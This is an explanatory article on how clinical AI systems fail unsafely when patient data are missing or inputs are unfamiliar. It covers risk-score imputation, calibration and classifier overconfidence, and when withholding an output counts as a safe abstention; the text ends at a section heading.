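# When clinical AI answers without enough information: unsafe failure and safe abstention

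## What counts as an unsafe failure and what counts as a safe abstention

A clinical AI system uses data about a patient to produce a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation. Examples include risk calculators in hospital record software, classifiers for scans and photographs, and language models that answer medical questions. Any of them can produce an output when it has too little information about the patient or when the case is outside its competence, and that output can look exactly like a well-founded one. The patient-safety literature has called this the unsafe failure mode since 2019. The alternative is abstention, in which the system withholds its output and a person decides instead.

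A hypothetical 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and software calculates her HEART score, a standard estimate of how likely such pain is to mean serious heart trouble. The score adds up five items, each worth up to two points: the patient's account of the pain, the electrocardiogram, age, risk factors, and troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. A total of three or less means low risk, four to six moderate risk, and seven or more high risk. She gets one point for her age and one for her high blood pressure. Nobody has tested her blood for troponin, but the software counts the missing result as zero, calculates a total of two points and displays "low risk".

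Her real score may be two, three or four, and four is no longer low risk. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, uses the same arithmetic to show when a missing troponin result matters. If a patient already has two points, the result could move her from low to moderate risk, so somebody has to ask for it. A patient with no points would score only two even with the worst result, so the software can display "low risk" without it.

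### The 2019 definition

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) named this fault the "unsafe failure mode" in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, and placed it among the problems to expect soonest. They wrote for clinical safety staff who assess machine-learning products. They define an unsafe failure as a prediction that a system makes with no confidence in its accuracy, or without enough information to make it. Their example closely resembles the case of the woman with chest pain. A decision-support system predicts a low risk of disease while relevant data are missing, and the clinician, who sees no statement of confidence, may not realise how unreliable the prediction is.

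They propose that the system fail safe and "refuse to make a prediction either way". They call this best practice when confidence is low, but say only that a similar stop may be necessary when inputs are missing or unlike the training data. Refusing to predict "either way" also rules out calling every incomplete case high risk. Vera Zúñiga defends doing so as a last resort. When nobody can supply the missing value, she argues, the software should assume the highest risk category still possible. In simulations with a clinician who sometimes could not answer, this put roughly one patient in ten into too high a category. By the 2019 standard, the assumed category is still a prediction, though it probably does less damage than a false "low", and doctors can recognise it as a fallback if the screen labels it as one.

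Challen and colleagues also drew up questions for safety staff to put to a system's makers. They cover whether the system estimates its confidence, whether its predictions can be interpreted, and whether it can recognize an input unlike its training data and adjust its confidence. They also cover how the system conveys its certainty so as to prevent automation bias, in which clinicians accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence. None covers what the system does when a required value is missing, which is odd because missing data is the paper's own example. A safety officer could get satisfactory answers to every question from the makers of the chest-pain software without learning about the zero.

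### Where the idea of failing safely comes from

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), which Challen and colleagues cite for the fail-safe remedy, applies a definition of safety from general engineering to machine learning. Under this definition, making something safe means reducing both the risk of harmful events and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when missing knowledge leaves the probabilities unknown or only partly known. Standard training addresses risk by minimising the average error over a sample of past cases, but it does nothing about future patients who differ from the sample or kinds of patient the sample hardly contains.

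Varshney lists four engineering strategies for safety. One is "safe fail," which means that a system remains safe when it fails at its job. Electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers, and the dead man's switch that stops a train when the driver lets go all work this way. The machine-learning counterpart is the reject option. Instead of giving a prediction, the model reports that it cannot give a reliable one, and a human operator examines the case.

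How well rejection works depends on what triggers it. A classifier for skin lesions, for example, draws a boundary between benign and malignant, and usually rejects cases close to that boundary. This works where the training data are dense, because the boundary runs through a region where the two kinds of lesion really do overlap. But Varshney warns that where the data are sparse, the boundary follows from assumptions built into the algorithm, and distance from it means very little. A lesion of a kind absent from the training data can lie far from the boundary and so be classified with high confidence. Varshney therefore recommends always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a human, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

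A confidence figure is of use only if it matches how often the answers are right. This match is called calibration. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid c = p) = p$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the system's answer, $y$ the true one and $c$ the stated confidence. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. To measure departures from this, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated system. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, treats calibration as the foundation of reliability, but adds a separate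 demand: stated uncertainty should rise when inputs drift away from the training data.

The separate requirement is necessary because calibration is measured across a group of patients and doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any one of them. A program that ignored its inputs and gave every patient the department's true average risk would be perfectly calibrated. A chest-pain model may be very well calibrated over last year's patients, nearly all of whom had a troponin result, and still be far off for the few who had none.

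### Judging by the evidence or by the outcome

Two questions sort the possible cases. Was the information sufficient, and did the system give an answer?

| | Answer given | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Information sufficient** | Supported answer, which can still turn out wrong | Needless abstention |
| **Information insufficient** | Unsafe failure, if nothing shows the lack | Safe abstention, if someone able to act takes over in time |

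Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, use various names for the two errors. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatry benchmark, uses "under-abstention" when a model diagnoses before it has enough evidence and "over-abstention" when it withholds a diagnosis that the evidence supports.

Scoring systems allow an exact test of whether information is sufficient. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) fills in the missing items with the values that give the lowest possible total, $S_{\min}$, then with those that give the highest, $S_{\max}$, and compares both with the threshold $T$ at which the decision changes. If $S_{\min} \geq T$ or $S_{\max} < T$, the missing values cannot change the decision, so the information is sufficient even though it is incomplete. If $S_{\min} < T \leq S_{\max}$, it is insufficient. For the woman with chest pain, the totals are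 2 and 4 and the threshold for moderate risk is 4, so the software should not have displayed a category. The test is strict because it counts improbable values along with probable ones. Taken literally, it lets a one-in-a-thousand possibility block an answer, which is too cautious for many medical decisions.

Suppose the laboratory later runs her troponin and finds it normal. Her score was two all along, so "low risk" was correct. The answer was still an unsafe failure, because the software had no grounds for it when the doctor read it.

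Vera Zúñiga's figures give the best reason to count a premature answer as unsafe even when it is correct. Across 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six calculators, a program that read missing values as normal answered before there was enough evidence to determine the category in 40% of cases. It still got 91.2% of all categories right, which means that at least three in four of its premature answers were correct. When Vera Zúñiga applied the same convention to 584 published case reports of real patients, it got 69% of the categories right, and 22% for the HEART score. Accuracy presumably fell because journals publish cases of unusual and very ill patients, for whom a missing value is a poor sign of a normal one. A hospital could have learned little about the second group from an error count taken on the first.

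When software computes the score, it can check whether a troponin result exists, but whether the score was wrong becomes clear only days later, or never if the patient goes home and does not return.

Some researchers count an answer given without enough information as unsafe only if it is wrong. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, define an "unsafe premature decision rate" that excludes early diagnoses that proved correct. Tahermazandarani and colleagues reserve "unsafe" for answers that are both wrong and given with confidence above a set threshold. There are good reasons for this. A lucky answer does not harm the patient who receives it, and Varshney's definition ties safety to harmful events. Doctors also routinely act on incomplete evidence, so a definition that counted every such decision as unsafe would label much of ordinary medical practice unsafe.

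The hardest objection is that datasets record what the patient had but rarely whether the evidence was enough to say so. Yang and Wu concede that their dataset has no label for when a model should have abstained. Human judgement is an imperfect substitute for such labels. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge whether an expert would decline to answer each of 49 deliberately altered medical questions. The annotators said yes for 38 and thought a clinician could reasonably answer the other 11 with high confidence.

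The definition covers only answers given on insufficient evidence, which is narrower than incomplete evidence, and it exempts any answer that shows its own weakness, so it does not condemn medicine as a whole. A screen that displays "provisionally low, troponin outstanding" is not an unsafe failure. A standing disclaimer under every result does not qualify for the exemption, because it does not distinguish this patient from the rest. The labelling problem is harder to resolve. A few lines of code can decide whether the evidence suffices for a score, but two careful clinicians may disagree about whether it suffices for an open-ended diagnosis, and a measured rate of unsafe failure then reflects their disagreement. Errors remain the better measure of harm already done, but a designer who wants to prevent the harm has only the state of the evidence to work with.

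### Three gaps and two kinds of uncertainty

Evidence can fall short in three ways, and the repairs differ.

When a fact about the patient is missing, such as the troponin result, the remedy is to get it. For this reason, Yang and Wu distinguish two kinds of abstention. A system may ask for another piece of information that could settle the matter, or it may defer by passing the case to a clinician.

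Even when a patient's record is complete, the input may be unlike anything in the training data. Challen and colleagues mention a system for reading retinal scans that worked well on images from one scanner but not on images from another. More information about the patient would not have helped; the developers had to find a way to normalise the images. A doctor can see that a blood test is missing, but this kind of mismatch is harder to spot. In a follow-up, *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, Challen (2019) asks how clinicians can be confident that a system is appropriate for a given patient without knowing in depth how its developers trained it.

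The model may also lack the necessary medical knowledge. For example, the question may be clear and the patient ordinary, but the answer depends on an interaction between two rarely prescribed drugs that the training text hardly covered. This gap mainly affects language models, because people can ask them anything, and it can be filled by consulting a reference work or a specialist.

Research on language models classifies the reasons for withholding an answer a little differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) groups them into problems with the query, gaps in the model's knowledge and conflicts with human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) still uses this scheme. It gives the examples of a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which does not specify which film of that name, and a question about who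 wrote a novel that does not exist. The first resembles a missing patient fact and the second a gap in knowledge. The scheme has no separate category for inputs unlike the training data, which matters more for scans than for chat. Conflicts with human values are discussed below, under policy refusal.

All three gaps produce epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more information could reduce. For the woman with chest pain, a blood test would complete her score. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when everything that can be measured is known. For example, a 76-year-old man has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. His doctors know every item of his CHADS₂ score, which estimates his stroke risk. His age and blood pressure give him two points, enough to count as high risk. Some men with his results will have a stroke next year and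 most will not, but nobody can tell which group he will be in.

For the man, the system should give the probability, because no test or second opinion would improve on it and withholding it would be needless abstention. For the woman, the system should stop and ask. A single confidence figure does not distinguish the two cases, because "50%" can mean either that half of such patients fall ill or that the model was trained on very few such patients. Varshney's warning about boundaries describes the same confusion. Uncertainty is largely aleatoric close to a boundary in dense data, but far from the boundary in sparse data it is epistemic, and the usual trigger for abstention misses it.

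The division can also change over time. A better scan might one day show which of the men with atrial fibrillation are about to have a stroke, and some of the uncertainty that is aleatoric today would then be due to a missing test.

### When withholding an answer is safe

An abstention is safe only if it leads to some other action. Unlike a fuse, which makes a house safe by cutting the current, software that withholds a risk score leaves the patient as ill as before. The abstention must therefore be visible, come in time, reach someone who can act, and identify what information is missing.

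A safe abstention must be visible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on everyday tasks outside medicine, credits an abstention only if the agent explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. An agent gets no credit for stopping halfway without saying so, or for carrying out the critical action while expressing doubts about it. For hospitals, Khashu (2026), in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, argues on conceptual grounds, without new data, that a system whose performance degrades should switch to a mode that keeps humans in control, because a system that fails silently may go on influencing decisions long after it has become unreliable.

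An otherwise sound abstention can be unsafe if it comes too late. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancel a traveller's flight before finding that no suitable replacement exists, and only then report the problem, leaving the traveller with no booking. A clinical equivalent would be software that stops a running drug order and then finds that it cannot compute the new dose because nobody entered the patient's weight. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, write that handing over to a person suits only applications with enough time for it. Where a machine acts within milliseconds, the best option is a controlled stop, like that of a dead man's switch.

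The remaining conditions concern the person who receives the abstention. Machcha and colleagues describe abstention by a clinician as deferring, requesting more information or ordering further tests, each of which starts a next step. A message does not start one if it goes to a log nobody reads, and if it reads only "unable to assess", the doctor has to work out which of a dozen inputs was at fault. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* (Oke, 2026) has a related requirement that a missing prerequisite must be detectable and must never pass for successful completion. The paper proposes a design for hospital data systems that nobody has yet evaluated in full.

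A blank screen meets almost none of these requirements. The doctor cannot tell it apart from a slow connection or a patient nobody has entered yet, and it doesn't show which test is missing or alert anyone. A silent crash is worse in alarms, a common kind of system. Software that monitors a ward for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, displays nothing when it detects no sign of sepsis, and also displays nothing when it crashes. The crash is an unsafe failure because staff read the blank display as "no sign of sepsis", which in effect gives every patient on the ward a reassuring result with no evidence behind it.

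For the woman with chest pain, a safe abstention might be one line on the doctor's screen while she is still in the department: "HEART category not determined: no troponin result. Order test?" The line would appear without a default "low" or a score left over from an earlier visit. Tahermazandarani and colleagues use "safe abstention" in a weaker sense, for a model that picks the option "insufficient information" in a multiple-choice exam. That choice is visible, but an exam has no clinician ready to take over the patient's care.

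### Policy refusal

A language model may also decline to answer when it has both the facts and the knowledge it needs. For example, a nurse asks a chatbot how much paracetamol damages an adult's liver. The question is complete and the answer is in any pharmacology textbook, but the developer has trained the model not to discuss harmful doses, so it replies that it cannot help. This is a policy refusal, which does not depend on whether the model has enough information. The rule may be a good one, because the next person to ask may be suicidal.

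Wen and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include policy refusals. Under their definition, the system withholds its answer in full if the question is unanswerable, the model has no confidence in its answer, or the exchange conflicts entirely with human values. This is reasonable for a general chatbot, since all three cases end in the same behaviour, but in a clinic the difference matters to whoever receives the reply. If the system abstains because information is missing, a nurse can find that information and ask again. After a policy refusal, nothing she adds about the patient should change the outcome, and if the wording is vague she may conclude that medicine has no answer. Tests also need to count the two separately, because a benchmark that scores them alike gives a model as much credit for declining every question about drug doses as for flagging a missing blood test.

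## How risk scores turn missing patient data into a number

A risk score is a formula, and a formula cannot run with an empty slot. When a value is missing at the bedside, the software has to stop or put something in the slot, and what it puts there can decide whether anyone looks at the patient. Suppose a hospital ward uses a model that estimates the risk of sepsis from lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The model, invented for this example, is

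$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -4 + 0.8 \times \text{lactate}$$

where $p$ is the risk of sepsis, the left side is its log-odds, and lactate is in millimoles per litre. A normal lactate of 1 gives a risk of 3.9%, and a raised lactate of 4 gives 31%. The software alerts a nurse when the risk reaches 10%.

A man on the ward has a fever, and nobody has measured his lactate. Of earlier patients in his condition, 70% had a lactate of 1 and 30% had a lactate of 4.

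### The number the software should give

Without the test result, the best estimate is the risk averaged over the values the lactate might plausibly have, each weighted by how likely it is given everything else in the record:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x_{\text{obs}}, m) = \int P(Y=1 \mid x_{\text{obs}}, x_{\text{mis}})\; p(x_{\text{mis}} \mid x_{\text{obs}}, m)\; dx_{\text{mis}}$$

Here $Y=1$ means that the patient has sepsis, $x_{\text{obs}}$ stands for the known values, $x_{\text{mis}}$ for the missing one, and $m$ for the fact that it is missing. The first term under the integral is the ordinary model, and the second is the spread of plausible lactates. The formula assumes that once the lactate is known, the earlier gap in the record adds nothing more about sepsis. With only two possible values, the integral shrinks to a short sum:

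$$0.7 \times 3.9\% + 0.3 \times 31\% \approx 12\%$$

The software should therefore alert the nurse. If it fills the gap with the normal value of 1, it displays 3.9% and stays silent.

Even the correct 12% doesn't show the nurse how much a lactate test could change the estimate. A patient with a measured lactate of 2.5 also has a risk of 12%, and another lactate test would not be expected to change it. Testing the feverish man's lactate would move his risk under the model to either 3.9% or 31%. A line such as "12%, lactate not measured, 4% to 31% depending on the result" would show the nurse this.

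### What programs do with the blank

Statisticians call filling in a missing value imputation. Programs differ in how they do it, and the feverish man's score differs accordingly.

| Method | What the program does | Result for the feverish man |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Stops until someone enters a lactate | No figure |
| Normal value | Enters 1 | 3.9%, no alert |
| Average value | Enters an average lactate, here 1.9 | 7.7%, no alert |
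| Single estimate | Predicts his lactate from his other values | 7.7% if the prediction is 1.9, no alert |
| Multiple imputation | Draws several plausible lactates, calculates a risk for each and averages the risks | About 12%, alert |
| "Missing" flag | Enters a placeholder and adds a term to the formula for the gap | Roughly the sepsis rate among similar past patients with no lactate |
| Default branch | Sends him down a preset branch wherever a decision tree splits on lactate | Depends on the branch |

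Filling in a missing lactate with the average value tends to underestimate risk. The risk curve bends upwards as long as risks stay below 50%, so the risk at the average lactate is lower than the average of the risks across the possible lactate values. Filling in a single predicted value causes the same problem, even when the prediction is good.

Users are certain to notice missing data only when the program refuses to give a score. If it fills the gap with a normal value, an average or a single estimate, it shows an ordinary percentage, and users can't see the substitution unless the developers mark it on the screen. Multiple imputation produces a range of risks that the screen could show, but programs usually pool them into one figure. A flag for missing data changes the calculation but not necessarily the display. Default branches in decision trees are the hardest to trace, because a model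 may contain hundreds of trees. XGBoost, a widely used program for building them, picks the branch that better fits past patients with the same gap during training, so possibly no clinician has ever considered the choice.

Developers can also fit a separate equation for each combination of inputs that might be available. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues call these pattern sub-models in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025). This approach avoids filling in missing values, but $P$ inputs require $2^P$ equations. Twenty inputs would require more than a million, with data from hardly any patients to fit most of them.

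### Severity scores that count a blank as normal

Intensive care units use severity scores to predict how many of their patients will die. One of these, APACHE III, gives zero points to both normal and missing values (*The impact of missing components of the Acute Physiology Score*, 2005), so nobody can tell from the total which values were missing.

*Impact of Missing Physiologic Data* (2017) measured how missing data affected another score, SAPS 3, in 107,310 patients from 63 Swedish units. At least one value was missing in 40.9% of admissions. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.92 for patients with complete data, 1.05 with one value missing and 1.10 with two. The score predicted too many deaths among patients with complete data and too few among the others, and these errors nearly cancelled out, so the ratio across all patients was 0.99.

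The AUROC, the most common measure of accuracy, did not reveal this problem. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.84 with complete data and 0.89 with two values missing. The score still ranked patients well, but its percentages became too low. Good ranking is little help when an alert depends on a fixed threshold, as in the lactate example.

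In *Impact of missing values*, Hayakawa, Uchino and colleagues (2024) also found, among 61,357 patients from 57 Japanese units, that the more values were missing, the further predicted mortality fell below actual mortality. Health services compare hospitals by the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, so a unit that runs fewer tests can appear to give worse care.

Still, treating missing values as normal often works. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026) applied an updated organ-failure score to 29,820 admissions to four Swedish units in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*. The liver value was missing on the first day in 27.7% of admissions. When the researchers counted missing first-day values as normal, the score had an AUROC of 0.81 for death within 30 days. With multiple imputation instead, it separated survivors from non-survivors less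 well.

The explanation is probably how doctors order the test. The liver item depends on bilirubin, and *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* notes that doctors normally measure it when they suspect liver trouble. That study assumed a normal value only for missing bilirubin and excluded patients with other missing values. RISC III, a score for severely injured patients, has a more flexible rule. According to *Prediction of risk of death in severely injured patients*, it treats a missing value as normal unless the patient's other data suggest otherwise, but it requires age and injury severity. Its developers checked the substitutes against patients who had both values on record. Setting a rule for each item takes more work than scoring every missing value as zero, but it is much easier to defend.

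### A test nobody ordered

Missing data that carries information about the patient is called informative missingness. A doctor who thinks a patient is stable does not order a lactate test, so the lack of a result reflects the doctor's judgement. This is why the weights in the formula above depend on $m$ as well as on the known values.

Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preserving Informative Presence* using VC-MAES, a commercial early-warning model for general wards that predicts death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within six hours. When a laboratory value is missing, the model uses the patient's last result, or a normal value if there is none. The researchers ran it on 6,039 admissions to a Korean hospital, without showing its predictions to staff. Lactate was missing for more than 80% of the patients who stayed stable and for 7.4% of those who deteriorated.

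The model reached an AUROC of 0.918 when its usual normal values replaced missing data. Random values close to the average lowered this to 0.883, and multiple imputation lowered it to 0.827. At a setting that caught 80% of deteriorations, the near-average values raised the share of stable patients wrongly flagged from 14.5% to 21.7%. In a separate experiment, a model trained on age and vital signs reached an AUROC of 0.831. A second model, trained on the same data plus a yes-or-no item for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, reached 0.849.

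The comparison probably favours normal values somewhat, since the model's makers designed it to use them. But the researchers drew the near-average values separately for patients who did and did not deteriorate, which a hospital couldn't do because it wouldn't yet know which patients would deteriorate. Even with this advantage, the near-average values did worse. Several of the researchers work for AITRICS, the company that made the model.

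Part of a high AUROC obtained this way comes from the doctors' own suspicions, which they already know about. A patient they have wrongly judged to be stable will have few tests, and the normal values entered for the missing ones will keep his score low too, although a second opinion would be most useful for him. The Korean hospital also formally assesses consciousness only in intensive care, so the researchers entered the fully alert score for every ward patient, including any who were drowsy.

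A flag that marks a value as missing captures the doctors' judgement more directly. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, tested this flag against other methods that can run on a single new patient. They predicted bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, using 30,862 catheter episodes at a Belgian hospital and 100 random splits into training and test data. The flag did best, with an average AUROC of up to 0.782. Filling gaps with the median or most common value reached 0.776, and filling them with a single estimate based on the other values reached 0.768. The differences were small, and the simplest methods performed about as well as the elaborate ones.

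A risk score can become wrong when the reasons for missing data change. Suppose developers train a sepsis model at a hospital where doctors test almost everyone who looks ill, so only 5% of untested patients have a lactate of 4. The model learns to give patients flagged as missing a lactate result a risk of about 5%. A second hospital has a slower laboratory, and 30% of its untested patients have a lactate of 4. The average risk among all its untested patients is 12%, but the model still displays 5% and no alert sounds.

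Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, used synthetic data to show that a model with a missing-data flag performs as expected only if values go missing for the same reasons in use as in development. He adds that using the model can change those reasons. For example, once doctors have a score chart that lists cholesterol, they may start to order cholesterol tests for patients they would not have tested before. Gao and colleagues found a gradual change at their own hospital, where doctors rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of the model's inputs, after 2017.

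A missing value can mean different things in different intensive care registries. In *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model*, researchers calculated the same severity score for patients in two registries, NICE and CCAA. For NICE, they presumed that clinicians had considered a missing value normal, so they gave it zero points. For CCAA, they used multiple imputation because a hospital might have lacked the means to run the test. *Comparison of pediatric scoring systems for mortality in septic patients* notes that doctors may also leave out a test because a small child can spare little blood, however worried they are.

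Sometimes a missing value is a sign that the patient is sicker. In US trauma records, *Evaluating the validity of multiple imputation for missing physiological data* found no respiratory rate for 50.3% of patients who died in the emergency department, against 6.7% of those sent to an ordinary ward. Perhaps staff trying to save a dying patient have no time to record it. In Uganda, *Prospective validation of pediatric disease severity scores to predict mortality* found that five of the seven items in one score were missing more often for feverish children who died than for those who survived. Counting missing items as abnormal raised the share of deaths the score caught from 82% to 86%, but lowered the share of survivors it classified correctly from 82% to 77%.

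### Testing a model with its gaps

Researchers may fill in missing patient data one way when they measure a model's accuracy, while the hospital's software fills it in another way. Tsvetanova and colleagues studied when this difference matters by simulating 600 combinations of conditions, with 100,000 patients for building each model and 100,000 for testing it. They conclude that if the software will accept missing values, developers should build and test the model with the same filling method the software will use. Mismatched methods generally made the model less accurate, biased the estimate of its accuracy, or both.

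If the software will require complete data, they recommend multiple imputation for any gaps in the development and test data, using the patient's outcome to help estimate the missing values. At the bedside, the outcome isn't known yet. Even with the outcome included, imputation failed when the chance of a gap depended on both the missing value and the outcome. That pattern is quite plausible in a hospital, and the recorded data alone can't rule it out.

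Many developers do not report enough for a buyer to check how their models handle missing data. Gao and colleagues cite their earlier review of 16 models for catheter infections. For 11 of these models, the developers did not report how much data was missing or how they handled it. No developers discussed what to do when a new patient has missing data.

### The case for filling gaps

A rule that withheld a score whenever any field was blank would seem safe but would often be useless. QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years from English general practice records. In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) developed it from the records of 7.89 million patients. Only 28.5% of the women and 24.6% of the men had complete data on blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index and smoking,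 so the rule would have left about three in four people without a score. Some of those records go back to 1998, and today's are probably more complete.

QRISK3 fills in missing patient data with fixed rules, which *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* describes. It estimates blood pressure, body mass index and the cholesterol ratio from age and sex. It treats people with no recorded smoking status as non-smokers, those with no recorded ethnicity as white, and those with no record of a disease as not having it. The estimates from age and sex can be too high or too low, but the smoking rule can only err by giving a smoker too low a score.

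Suppliers apply these rules differently. QRISK's public demonstration page, which is not for clinical use, invites users to leave cholesterol, blood pressure and body mass index blank if they don't know them. Full Health Medical's *QRISK3®* requires a cholesterol ratio but estimates the other two if they are missing. Skyline's *QRISK3 Calculator* requires all three. A patient with a cholesterol result but no blood pressure reading therefore gets a percentage from Full Health Medical's software and none from Skyline's.

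The American equivalent, PREVENT, is stricter. The American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide* warns that the equations are not validated for people with missing required values. The association's *PREVENT FAQs* explain that tests that are not appropriate for everyone, such as a long-term measure of blood sugar, belong to separate add-on equations. Having separate equations for these tests is a small, workable version of the pattern sub-model.

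*The coverage gap in PREVENT* argues that strict data requirements leave many high-risk patients with no score, because the required laboratory values are often missing in the groups that most need accurate prediction. One 2026 guideline uses a PREVENT score of 7.5% as a threshold for starting certain drugs in some people with type 2 diabetes, so a patient without a score may miss a treatment. Standard imputation doesn't fully solve this, because whether a value is missing may be linked to risk. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reports a comparison between a group that met strict data requirements and a group with looser requirements and imputed values. PREVENT ranked patients about equally well in both, but appeared to underestimate risk more in the second group.

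Sometimes nobody can supply the missing value. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a project in which hospital software calculated the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery while the patient was already under anaesthetic, so the doctor could no longer ask any unanswered questions. The project's researchers built models to estimate the missing answers from the rest of the record. They considered this better than entering an overall average or dropping the item.

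Default values are least risky when a low score does not rule out later assessment and a high score leads to a measurement. *Identification of patients for clinical risk assessment by prediction of cardiovascular risk* replaces missing cholesterol and blood pressure values with averages for 256 categories of people, defined by age, sex, smoking, diabetes and other conditions. The resulting score helps a practice decide whom to invite for a proper assessment. A score that is too low can still delay an invitation, but a doctor who sees the patient can replace the assumed cholesterol value with a measured one before deciding on treatment.

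## Why image and signal classifiers stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

Software can detect a missing blood test by its empty field, but an image has no empty fields. Suppose someone sends an X-ray of a hand to a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Every pixel has a value, so the program runs as usual and displays a probability of pneumonia. Researchers call this X-ray an out-of-distribution input because it is unlike the model's training data.

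### From pixels to percentages

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values, and an electrocardiogram (ECG), or heart tracing, is a series of voltages. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the results and usually replaces negative totals with zero. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, which describe patterns in the image. The last layer combines them into one score for each class, here "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

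The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for class $k$, and $K$ is the number of classes. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. If "pneumonia" scores 2 and "no pneumonia" scores 0, the probability of pneumonia is $7.39 / (7.39 + 1)$, or 88%. If the same pattern is five times as strong, the scores are 10 and 0, and the probability is 99.995%.

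The formula that converts a classifier's scores into percentages uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 10 and 8 give 88% for the higher-scoring class, and so do scores of −8 and −10, which are so low that the image hardly resembles either class. The percentages for pneumonia and no pneumonia must add up to 100%, even if the image is an X-ray of a hand. A result of 50% each wouldn't mean "neither", because a chest X-ray with a doubtful shadow can get the same result.

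Developers can design a classifier to allow for the answer "none of these". One way is to calculate a separate probability for each diagnosis, as the classifier in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) does. These probabilities don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low at once. But nothing in the training makes them low for a disease missing from the training data. Another way is to add an "unseen" class and train it on examples of odd images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this doesn't solve the problem either. One likely reason is that developers have to choose the odd images in advance, and a hospital will eventually produce different ones.

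### Why the scores can be so large

Most common image networks replace negative numbers with zero, an operation known as ReLU, or do something similar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks become almost certain about inputs far enough from the training data.

The proof rests on the fact that a ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, $s_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Now multiply an input $x$ by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. It eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there. From then on, the gap between two scores is

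$$s_1(\alpha x) - s_2(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + (a_1 - a_2)$$

The gap between the class scores grows linearly with $\alpha$, and softmax turns it into a probability that approaches 100%. Ignoring the constants, multiplying by five turns scores of 2 and 0 into 10 and 0. This happens in almost every direction, unless two classes have identical weights in the outer region. Training doesn't prevent it because the training data has no examples that far out.

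Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an image can't move infinitely far away and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues note that the same method can still produce images that get high confidence. They found that training networks to give every class equal probability on images of random noise was a partial remedy. It lowered confidence on noise and also on unrelated pictures.

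A more ordinary cause probably matters more in hospitals. An unfamiliar image can share a feature with a known class. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an aeroplane because the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier that identified instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled familiar images "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to robotic instruments that it had not been trained to recognise, filmed in operations on pigs.

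### What calibration leaves out

Developers check the pneumonia program's calibration on chest X-rays, so a good result tells them nothing about hands.

The usual way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a number $T$ chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar cases. With $T = 2$, scores of 10 and 0 become 5 and 0, which still give 99.3% confidence. In a classifier with two classes, temperature scaling can't change which of two images gets the higher confidence. If the hand ranked above most chest X-rays before scaling, it still does afterwards. When Gutbrod and colleagues used the confidence of a two-class brain-scan classifier to detect unfamiliar images, temperature scaling did not change the results.

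### A change of scanner

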